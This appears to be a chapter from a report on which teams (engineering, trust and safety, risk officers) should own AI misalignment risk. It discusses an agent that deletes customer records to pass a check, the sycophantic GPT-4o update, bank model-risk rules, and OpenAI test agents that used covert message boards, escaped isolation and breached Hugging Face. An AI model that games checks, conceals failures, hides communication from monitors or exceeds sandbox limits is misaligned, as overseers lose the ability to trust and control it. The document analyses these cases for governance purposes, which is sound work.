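Even if engineering owns misalignment risk, the department must still decide who responds to an alert. Software teams usually assign responsibility by component, so whoever built the payment system is on call for it and fixes it when it fails. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that agents disrupt this arrangement. A harmful action may involve the model, the author of the prompt, the owner of a tool and the manager who approved the agent. Ordinary alerts may also fail to go off, because they are triggered by errors, and an agent can delete the wrong records without producing one.

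In July 2026 Iyer proposed naming an owner for each place where an agent can go wrong. Each owner would have an alert to respond to and the authority to act on it.

| What needs an owner | Owner | What sets off the alert | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool the agent uses | Owner of the tool's specification | The tool has an effect it wasn't supposed to have | Disable the tool or hold it at one version |
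| The agent's sequence of actions | Owner of the agent or workflow | An effect outside the agreed scope | Stop the run and quarantine the workflow |
| Output passed to another team's system | Someone both teams name | Unusual variation in the output | Coordinate a rollback and correct records in both systems |
| Model version | Model owner | A change in behavior or a drop in quality | Return to an earlier version after checking the effects |
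| Unannounced changes | Change owner | A change in the model, prompt, tools or stored data | Freeze the system |

The row about other teams deals with a problem the distributor could easily overlook. Suppose the warehouse system read the customer database on Saturday and canceled the standing orders of every customer whose record was missing. Engineering could restore the 6,000 records on Monday, but the orders would still be canceled. Under Iyer's scheme, someone would already have the authority to correct both systems.

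None of the five owners is specifically assigned to find out why an agent misbehaved. The workflow's owner could stop the deletions and restart the agent with a narrower task without learning whether it had confused two tables or gamed the check. The scheme is better at containing failures than diagnosing them, which is odd for a proposal from engineering, since diagnosis is the strongest part of the engineers' claim.

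Iyer evaluated the scheme on three hypothetical teams, not a working one. The first builds ordinary software, the second uses AI that only makes recommendations, and the third uses agents that act on their own. Iyer scored how well each team could detect, contain and escalate a set of invented failures. Only the team with autonomous agents had serious gaps, in five of its 15 scenarios, and all five disappeared once it had owners for tools, sequences of actions and output passed to other teams.

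That result follows largely from the setup, because Iyer defined this team as one without those owners and gave lower scores where an owner was missing. Iyer acknowledges this and identifies the missing owners as the assumption that needs evidence. As evidence, Iyer lists public incidents and reports a questionnaire answered by three senior engineering managers, who recognized nearly all of the problems. Two of them wanted the proposed fix for output passed between teams but did "not see it happening".

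The scheme is also harder for a company that buys its model. Iyer cites research showing that the behavior of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023 without notice to users. The paper recommends that teams look for such changes instead of relying on a record of announced ones. The distributor could turn Friday's deletion into a test and run it every night against a copy of the database. If the agent failed the test after an update, the model owner could suspend it or rewrite its instructions, but would need the supplier's help to restore the old version.

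## What is the trust and safety staff's claim?

A nightly test catches only the failures that someone thought to test for. Trust and safety staff instead learn about problems from the people who run into them. Their cases usually concern users, but an AI agent can also break a written rule, and the people it affects can complain. A trust and safety team could therefore treat misalignment as another kind of bad behavior.

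### Rules, queues and penalties

The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Key Functions and Roles* divides trust and safety work among several groups. Policy staff write the rules, operations staff manage the reviewers who apply them, and investigators look for organized abuse. Engineers build the reporting tools and train models to find violations automatically. At a small company, one person may do several of these jobs.

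A case begins when a user reports something or software flags it. Zoom's *Our Tier Review System* describes four tiers of review and a set process for escalating difficult reports. Penalties usually rise with each violation. Under Udemy's *Escalation Process for Policy Violations*, instructors on the online course site first get a warning and then lose the ability to send announcements and direct messages. Services can also suspend or ban a user, and TSPA lists a report to the police as the most serious step. Staff also handle users' appeals, which TSPA's *Trust & Safety Curriculum Overview* covers as a separate topic.

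The distributor could handle its agent in much the same way. A written policy might forbid the agent from deleting a customer record just to make a check pass. The sales clerk who couldn't find a customer would file a report, and a reviewer would compare the agent's log with the policy. For a first violation, the agent might lose its permission to delete, a penalty that trust and safety staff call feature blocking. If the engineers thought the reviewer had misread the log, they could appeal.

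This approach suits an agent that does harm within its permissions, and security teams struggle to notice such harm. The reviewer asks whether the conduct was acceptable, regardless of what access the account had. Trust and safety staff have long experience with that question. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) cites a definition of the field as the study of how people cause harm online, "often using products the way they are designed to work".

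Penalties carry over less well to AI agents. A user who gets a warning may behave better for fear of losing the account, but a warning has no lasting effect on a model unless someone adds it to the model's instructions or training. Suspending one agent also leaves the same model running elsewhere in the company. Unlike a user's violation, which is mostly evidence about that user, an agent's violation may be evidence about every agent that runs on the same model.

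### Who writes the rules for a model

AI developers already write conduct rules for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's usage policies tell people how they may use its products, while its Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec includes guidance for agents, such as keeping actions in proportion to the goal and preferring reversible steps. A reviewer at the distributor could apply that guidance to the deletion of 6,000 records without knowing anything about machine learning.

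But trust and safety staff do not control the Model Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and the research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments give input. When training accidentally teaches a model to break the Model Spec, OpenAI treats the result as "a serious bug", which is how an engineer would describe the problem.

OpenAI also has a Model Policy team within its Safety Systems group. The team writes detailed rules on subjects such as mental health and teenagers' safety. In its *Model Policy Manager* job posting, OpenAI looks for someone who knows chemistry or biology and has experience enforcing policies for machine learning models. Another OpenAI posting extends the work to agents. These jobs resemble policy writing at a social network, although a biologist who had never worked in trust and safety might be a strong candidate.

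OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes a different team, which handles urgent user reports and escalations around the clock. Applicants should have at least five years of experience in trust and safety, content moderation or similar work. The analysts also look for trends in the cases that could inform changes to the model's behavior, so their work on complaints can indirectly change the model.

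At Anthropic, one team deals with both users' violations and the model's behavior. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the Safeguards team writes the policy for users, reviews violations, and warns users or closes their accounts. The team also discusses with the engineers who train Claude how the model should behave. It worked with ThroughLine, a crisis support company, to determine how Claude should respond to people who talk about self-harm, so that the model would not simply refuse to engage. When the team finds harmful outputs, it can work with the engineers to change the training rewards or the system prompt.

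This is the strongest existing example of trust and safety methods shaping a model's conduct. But Anthropic describes the team as identifying misuse and building defenses against it. For instance, its automated tools can add instructions to the model's prompt when a user seems to be writing malware, but this changes the model's behavior in response to the user's apparent misuse.

### The update that flattered its users

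In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had not intended this behavior and had discouraged it in its Model Spec, so the episode counts as misalignment even though no data was lost.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. It also included other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

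The update went through four kinds of checks. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail, based on interviews with over 40 current and former employees.

| Check before launch | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Results generally looked good, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy |
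| Safety tests that could block a launch | These mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off |

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

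OpenAI then had to weigh good numbers against a few experts' unease. It wrote that "we decided to launch the model" because of the positive signals from users in the trial. Neither account names who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. The share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

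OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, including the version the company had just restored. In March, he and other leaders had already received a stream of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, and promised changes to training and more testing by users before release. In a second explanation, on May 2, it said it would now treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early.

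### Whose warning was it?

The experts who sensed the problem worked much like trust and safety reviewers, comparing conduct with a written standard and using judgment where the standard didn't cover the case. But OpenAI describes them as "experienced model designers". They had spent years shaping the model, and a content moderator might have missed the change.

OpenAI's investigations team did the work closest to trust and safety. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and material showing child exploitation, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. The complaints that revealed the problem arrived on social media and in the chief executive's inbox. Engineers then found the cause in the model's training and removed the update.

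Engineers could also have caught the problem earlier with an ordinary evaluation. Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a system outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". If the incident was a bug, the remedy is better testing by engineers.

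The case is therefore good evidence for qualitative review and for letting reviewers delay a launch, but only weak evidence for this profession's claim. Trust and safety staff do have one skill that OpenAI lacked in March, turning scattered complaints into cases that someone can count and compare. It is impossible to know whether a proper queue would have led OpenAI to act sooner, and the April testers had a channel for their concerns but the company launched anyway.

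### When nobody complains

Trust and safety staff are trained on the assumption that the wrongdoer is a user. TSPA's curriculum covers types of abuse, moderation, appeals and investigations, but none of its headings concerns the conduct of an AI model. TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals* presents AI mainly as a tool for finding violations. A reviewer with this training would be well prepared to find an employee who had tricked the distributor's agent into purging accounts, but less prepared for an agent that had purged them on its own.

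The methods also depend on someone objecting. TSPA gives the example of a private group for buying and selling drugs, whose members won't report one another because they all benefit. A person who enjoys a chatbot's flattery is in a similar position, and may be even less likely to object if the harm builds up slowly. The distributor's customers didn't object because they could not see the database and did not know that their records were gone.

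Automatic detection can fill some of this gap. Anthropic summarizes interactions and then analyzes the summaries together, which can reveal a pattern that no single conversation would show. The company uses this to look for misuse, but a similar method might show that an agent deletes whatever blocks a check. Trust and safety staff would need to know what to look for and have access to the agent's logs, which at most companies belong to engineering or security. TSPA notes that automatic enforcement works best when the violation is clearly defined and that small services often lack the engineers to build it.

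### Staffing and standing

Trust and safety staff may have too little influence to win ownership of AI misalignment risk, even if their claim is good. For their 2026 study, Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety staff, most of whom had been managers or directors. They write that the occupation is "arguably" not yet a profession, since it requires no particular education, training or license. Interviewees said that colleagues saw them as a cost, or as people who blocked new products. They felt responsible for serious harm but often lacked the authority to prevent it.

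The interviews took place in 2023 and 2024, and nearly all the participants still worked in the technology industry, so the study may miss the views of people who lost their jobs and left. More recent reports are also discouraging. *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team* (Ascott, 2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that TikTok began laying off trust and safety staff around the world in February 2025. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, found in *New 5Rights report exposes how tech companies silence Trust & Safety teams* that executives frequently override safety recommendations and that staff have no clear way to challenge them.

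Trust and safety has a recognizable association, which Abbott thought a profession needed to press its claims in public, but its leaders have said little. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes panels at the field's main conference in 2025 on practical matters such as verifying ages and automating moderation. Its follow-up, *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025), describes a shift from defending human rights towards complying with regulations. Workers who feel unable to criticize their employer's policy on hate speech may find it no easier to criticize the launch of a new model.

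Some of the work is growing, however. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that automation is reducing routine moderation and making complex cases more important. PwC's *Seven trends for leaders navigating AI-era risk* lists the governance of AI agents at work as one of the field's trends. PwC sells advice to companies, so it has a reason to describe the field broadly, but staff who are losing routine work also have a reason to look for new problems.

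AI developers seem to value experienced trust and safety staff. OpenAI's *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* offers $252,000 to $335,000 a year, compared with $207,000 to $295,000 for the model policy manager. Dave Willner, the speaker in *Moderating AI and moderating with AI*, helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI. Trust and safety work may be moving to AI developers while it shrinks at social networks, which would do little for companies that only buy AI.

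### Complaints at an ordinary company

Companies like the distributor usually have no trust and safety team. Customers who have a problem with the company's AI will probably call customer service or their sales contact, and employees will tell a manager or the IT help desk.

AI suppliers give these companies some guidance. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* describes committed partners as "a second line of defense". Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests storing an ID with each request and assigning an ID to each user, so that the company can find users who break the rules. Anthropic recommends the stored IDs for tracing misuse, but they could also help connect a complaint to a particular run of an agent.

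Customer service is a reasonable place to start because several of the people Shulruff and Menking interviewed had worked in customer support, and OpenAI's *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response* places trust and safety operations within the company's support organization. But support staff at the distributor would treat a missing record as one customer's problem. When a customer calls about a late order, someone recreates the account, apologizes and closes the ticket. Six colleagues could do the same that week without anyone connecting the calls.

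The distributor could add a category to its ticket system for problems that might involve an AI agent and ask one person to read those tickets every week. That would cost very little. That person might notice that all seven missing customers had disappeared on the same Friday, but would still need an engineer to find out why.

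## What is the risk officers' claim?

Risk officers help the board decide how much failure the company can accept from an agent, and they question the people who build and run it. They rarely discover the agent's failures and almost never repair them. Someone reading the distributor's support tickets might trace seven missing customers to one Friday, and a risk officer would then ask whether seven is too many.

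Much of this work starts from the risk register. Before the deletion, an entry at the distributor might have read "AI agent damages customer data", followed by a likelihood, a cost, the existing controls and the head of data as owner. The board approves limits on acceptable loss, which risk officers call the company's risk appetite. One limit might be that staff must be able to restore any customer record within a day. When something goes wrong, the risk officer records a loss event, with its cause and cost, and checks whether the risk's rating in the register was correct. Risk officers also challenge managers' decisions. Before the distributor bought the agent, a risk officer could have asked why a tool for merging duplicates needed permission to delete.

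Security analysts, engineers and trust and safety reviewers can all establish that an agent misbehaved, but a limit determines when the company switches it off. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) makes such limits a priority in its advice to AI developers. It also recommends that organizations track important risks that nobody can measure yet, such as a badly specified objective. A risk register can include such a risk even if its likelihood is left blank.

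### The three lines model

The EU's code of practice for AI developers divides risk work according to the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) works out who would do each job at companies such as OpenAI and Google.

| Line | Job | Who would do it at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| First | Run the activity and manage its risks | Research leads and product managers, under the chief technology or scientific officer |
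| Second | Advise those managers, monitor them and challenge them | The risk team under the chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team |
| Third | Check everyone else's work and report to the board | Internal audit |

Schuett's main argument is that risks go unmanaged when two teams each assume the other is handling them. Assigning every risk to someone should close some of these gaps, and auditors should find others. Internal audit also gives the board information that doesn't depend on the executives the board oversees. A board that learns of a problem this way can overrule or replace the chief executive.

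The large technology companies already had risk teams, but these dealt mostly with threats to the business, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Schuett advises expanding their work to cover AI, because a new AI risk team "could lead to a diffusion of responsibilities". One can imagine the established team leaving the agent to the AI specialists, and the specialists leaving the loss of customer data to the established team. Schuett wants the chief risk officer to be the single person accountable for the risk management process. Smaller research labs usually had no risk team, so they would have to create one or give the work to people in other teams.

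He also advises against giving the oversight job to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk. But technical safety teams include many of the people who know most about misalignment, and one standard criticism of the three lines model is that risk teams lack the expertise to challenge the managers they oversee. A risk team at an AI developer would need to borrow specialists from the technical safety teams or hire its own.

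Schuett's warning is a plausible argument rather than a finding, and he acknowledges that there is little evidence for the model as a whole. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organization followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics have also made much the same complaint about the model that he makes about separate AI teams: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

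### How banks check their models

Banks have more experience than most companies checking models that someone else built. They use statistical models to decide who gets a mortgage, spot fraud and estimate losses in a recession. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on such models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's reference number. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

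The guidance made three practices standard. A bank keeps an inventory of its models and what each one is for. People who did not build a model validate it, normally before its first use. The bank then keeps monitoring it, because a model that worked last year may fail when customers or markets change.

Validators examine a model's design, data and assumptions, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a lending model predicted that 3 percent of a group of borrowers would default and 6 percent did, the validator can send the model back. Regulators call this "effective challenge". It requires reviewers with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and the influence to get it fixed, a combination few trust and safety teams have.

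### Agents fall outside the guidance

On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the inventory, validation and monitoring, but it weakens the validators' position. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, and they expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, describes the new approach as more proportional and less prescriptive. Reviewers still need enough independence to stay objective, but a capable engineer from another team might now qualify as easily as a risk officer.

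The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Its definition of a model would fit agents badly anyway, because it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. A validator can compare a predicted default rate with the actual one, but an agent that merges customer records makes no prediction to check.

Banks still have to manage the risks of agents because, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, the general expectations for risk management and governance continue to apply. How to meet them is less clear. Two opinion articles in American Banker discuss the gap. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must work out the governance of agents themselves, and recommends naming an accountable person for each agent. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes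 the exclusion to technology that changes too fast for any fixed framework.

Regulators then began to fill the gap, mostly by asking questions. In June they were asking banks about their use of AI but prescribing little, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). By October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

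The most detailed federal document is OCC (2026), a framework for the agency's examiners released on November 4. It covers generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. It suggests that banks classify each use of AI by what could go wrong and how much authority people have given the AI, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework imposes no new requirements on banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

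This approach suits risk officers because they can rank an agent by the damage it could do, even if they don't know how it was trained. Under the framework, examiners are also not to treat AI as a "separate and distinct risk category", so AI risks fall under categories that risk officers already manage, such as operational risk and compliance.

Misalignment could go unnoticed when its effects are split among those categories, however. Suppose a bank's lending, payments and customer service agents all run on one model that has learned to game the checks on its work. The bank might record a credit loss, an operational loss and a compliance breach. The OCC does not require banks to add up AI's contribution across categories, so perhaps nobody would notice that all three had the same cause.

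### Validating an agent that its supplier can change

Suppose a bank bought the distributor's agent to merge duplicate customer records. The 2026 guidance would not cover the agent, but the bank could still ask a validator to review it. The distributor could do the same, although none of these documents applies to it.

The validator would begin with the inventory entry, which would list the agent's purpose, what it must not do, the systems it can reach, who owns it, who can suspend it and which version of the supplier's model it runs on. Lost customer records can be hard to recover, so the validator would probably put the agent in a high-risk tier.

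The validator next reviews the design. Suppliers often keep their code, data and methods to themselves, and the Federal Reserve accepts in its guidance that a bank may have to judge a bought model without them. But the validator can still examine the task the bank has set. The bank assumes that if the agent passes the nightly consistency check, it has merged the records correctly. A validator who questioned this assumption would soon see, without access to the model, that the agent could also pass by deleting the troublesome records.

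The validator would then test the agent on a copy of the database that contains known duplicates and different customers with similar names. The agent can behave differently on the same input, so one successful run is weak evidence. If 300 runs produce no failure, the validator can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, because an agent that failed 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

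The job runs every night, so a 1 percent failure rate would mean three or four failures a year. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails less than once in ten years, the validator would need about 11,000 runs without a failure. The calculation assumes that the test resembles real work and that the agent doesn't behave better when it recognizes a test.

Then the supplier updates the model, and the 300 runs come from a version the bank no longer uses. The OCC's framework suggests reassessing an agent after a material change. But the supplier may be the only one who knows that anything has changed, and an update that is trivial for most customers could matter a lot for this task. The validator could ask for a contract that requires notice of updates and lets the bank stay on the old version while it tests the new one. A short test every night would help catch unannounced changes.

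Neither measure guarantees that the next version will work as intended, so the validator would also set conditions that apply to every version. The agent might have to stop after 50 deletions, and staff might have to keep a backup and be able to merge records by hand while the agent is suspended. A security team would choose largely the same controls, but the validator adds the authority to prohibit the agent's use unless they are in place.

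The bank could not simply blame the supplier if the agent failed. US regulators proposed new guidance on suppliers in September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities. The proposal was still open for comment in mid-November, when the agencies extended the deadline (Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)).

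### Independent, but dependent on reports

Risk officers have less to gain from a launch than the engineers who built the product. They can also take concerns to the board, which most other staff can't do. Some testers thought the flattering GPT-4o update felt slightly off. They might have had more influence if a chief risk officer had taken their concern to a board committee, although such a vague concern might not have persuaded the committee either.

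A risk officer can also compare misalignment with the company's other risks. The distributor has a limited budget, and its security chief, head of data and warehouse manager all want some of it. If one register lists all the risks, the risk officer might notice that better backups would protect the company against a misaligned agent, a confused one, a dishonest employee and a fire in the server room. The company could buy those backups before anyone knew why the agent deleted the records.

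But risk officers mostly know what other departments tell them. As Schuett notes, a risk team may not realize that it sees only what managers choose to show it. At the distributor, the agent reported that the merge was complete and the check had passed, so even an honest engineer would have told the risk officer on Friday evening that the project was going well.

The usual indicators can mislead in the same way. Risk teams often count incidents, but a falling count may mean that an agent is failing less or that people are noticing fewer of its failures. If an agent conceals a failure, the company's records show a completed job.

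Loss records also influence which risks get attention, as they seem to have done when banks modeled operational risk. A risk officer with five years of figures on late deliveries and none on misaligned agents will find it easier to argue for spending on late deliveries.

### Estimating a failure with no history

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to quantify AI risks. They focused on catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI. An agent that deletes customer records is a much smaller problem, but estimating its risk raises several of the same difficulties.

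The basic method is to break a possible disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each one. For the distributor, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance on any night that the agent tries to delete many genuine customers, a 1 in 10 chance that the limit of 50 deletions fails to stop it, and a 1 in 10 chance that nobody notices before the backup expires. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a permanent loss on any night, or about one loss every 27 years.

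The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, and with a misaligned agent they may not be. An agent that has learned to get past obstacles might delete records in batches of 49. It might also report success, so that nobody looks for a problem. If each safeguard then fails half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 400, or about one loss every 13 months. Most current risk models assume independence, according to Jackson and colleagues. Accounting for dependence is laborious, because a model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten quantities has 45.

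Historical data would normally reveal such a mistake. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that the workshop considered have not happened, and few people have documented the near misses. Evaluations help only partly, because they are better at showing that a model can do something than at showing how often it will do it or how much harm would follow. Unlike cyberattacks, loss of control also has no agreed list of the steps by which it might happen.

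A risk model also leaves out every scenario its builders didn't think of. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current methods may produce "lower bound estimates of risk". A lower bound can help a company decide what to fix first, but it cannot show that an agent is safe enough to use. That is a problem for risk officers, because they can't set a limit on acceptable loss without some idea of how bad things could get.

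Rough estimates can still be useful. Two risk models may give different figures for the expected damage, but both may show that backups would reduce it more than staff training would. Analysts can vary each assumption to see which ones change the result, and test parts of a model separately. For example, the distributor could measure how often its deletion limit works, even if it cannot measure how often the agent will try to get around it.

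Few people are experts in both AI and the relevant field, so some workshop participants wanted to see whether language models could provide estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues warn that this would be circular, because the models making the estimates would be closely related to the systems being assessed. The same concern applies when a risk officer asks a chatbot how often agents conceal their failures.

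### Who should make the estimate?

The workshop did not settle who should build these risk models. Some participants thought AI developers should produce at least the basic ones, and that outside evaluators should check and extend them with independent information. Participants also warned against letting one organization sell services to a developer and later audit it. The examples they discussed included insurers and Underwriters Laboratories, which tests product safety. Corporate risk departments were not among them, perhaps because the workshop was about harm to society rather than losses to one company.

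Barrett and colleagues propose that an organization should take on the risk tasks for which it has much better information or capability than others in the supply chain, a principle that could extend to ordinary companies. The agent's supplier can better estimate how often the model deletes whatever blocks a check, while the distributor knows its deletion limit, its backups and what a lost customer costs. But the danger in the example above came from the agent's tendencies defeating the distributor's safeguards, and neither company can estimate that danger without information from the other.

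A risk officer could at least ask the supplier for its figures and keep a list of the assumptions behind the combined estimate. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing the evidence for each assumption and how confident people are in it. Workshop participants generally agreed that updates should happen when new evidence appears, not only on scheduled dates. At the distributor, one assumption might be that staff will notice a mass deletion because the agent reports what it has done. The risk officer should revise that assumption on Monday, the day of the sales clerk's discovery, even if the next risk review is in March.

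## What happened when OpenAI's warnings reached different teams?

A risk officer can correct a mistaken assumption only if someone passes on the evidence against it. Between May and July 2026, several groups of staff at OpenAI saw signs that agents they were testing were misbehaving. Testing continued, and in July the agents broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report on who noticed what, how they classified it and what they decided, though the account has some gaps.

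The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### The warnings before the breach

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another inside a service for installing software. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was or what it did next. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan that covered triage, investigation and external reporting, and employees could flag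 potential incidents. But someone first had to decide that the sighting was a potential incident, and to people busy training models, it may have looked like more odd agent behavior.

On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a check of many machines on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

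OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons, but one can guess at them. A port sweep normally suggests an intruder, but these responders had found a harmless-looking explanation, since the purpose of the test was to make agents hack. An alignment researcher might have been more troubled by the messages, because the agents were supposed to be working alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". Anyone who underestimated them in the same way in June would have seen little danger in letting the run continue.

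The responders also missed that agents had gained administrator access to the software service the day before the alert. OpenAI found the evidence only after heavy agent activity caused an outage late on July 4. On July 5 responders discovered an unauthorized account and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and rebuilt the service. On July 6 OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker.

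In Abbott's terms, the responders diagnosed a compromised service and treated it by repairing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the repair wiped the message board only as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know that the board existed or understand why the messages mattered. Yet a team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it again on June 27, so OpenAI already had the information it needed to make a different diagnosis.

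Hacking tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the first board, so repairing the service could not undo any habits the model had learned from it.

### How OpenAI found out

The breach lasted from July 11 to July 13, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. The date comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation by METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it. On July 17 OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

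OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, about unusual requests involving logins and permissions. The agents had triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody had a reason to connect it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

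On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognized two of the credentials from its own investigation and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had left its systems alone after July 13, although Hugging Face could eventually have traced the server name.

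### Rival diagnoses

The first public argument was about whether the agents had gone "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said they had cheated on a task they were given, not gone rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended. Hobbhahn said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

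Woodward and Hobbhahn disagreed less than it seems, because cheating of this kind counts as misalignment even if the agents had no wish to rebel. Woodward also called it "probably slightly reckless" to let an agent get that far. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, went further and focused on the company rather than the agents. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On that view, the important question is who approved the test conditions, and a risk officer would ask it before the test began.

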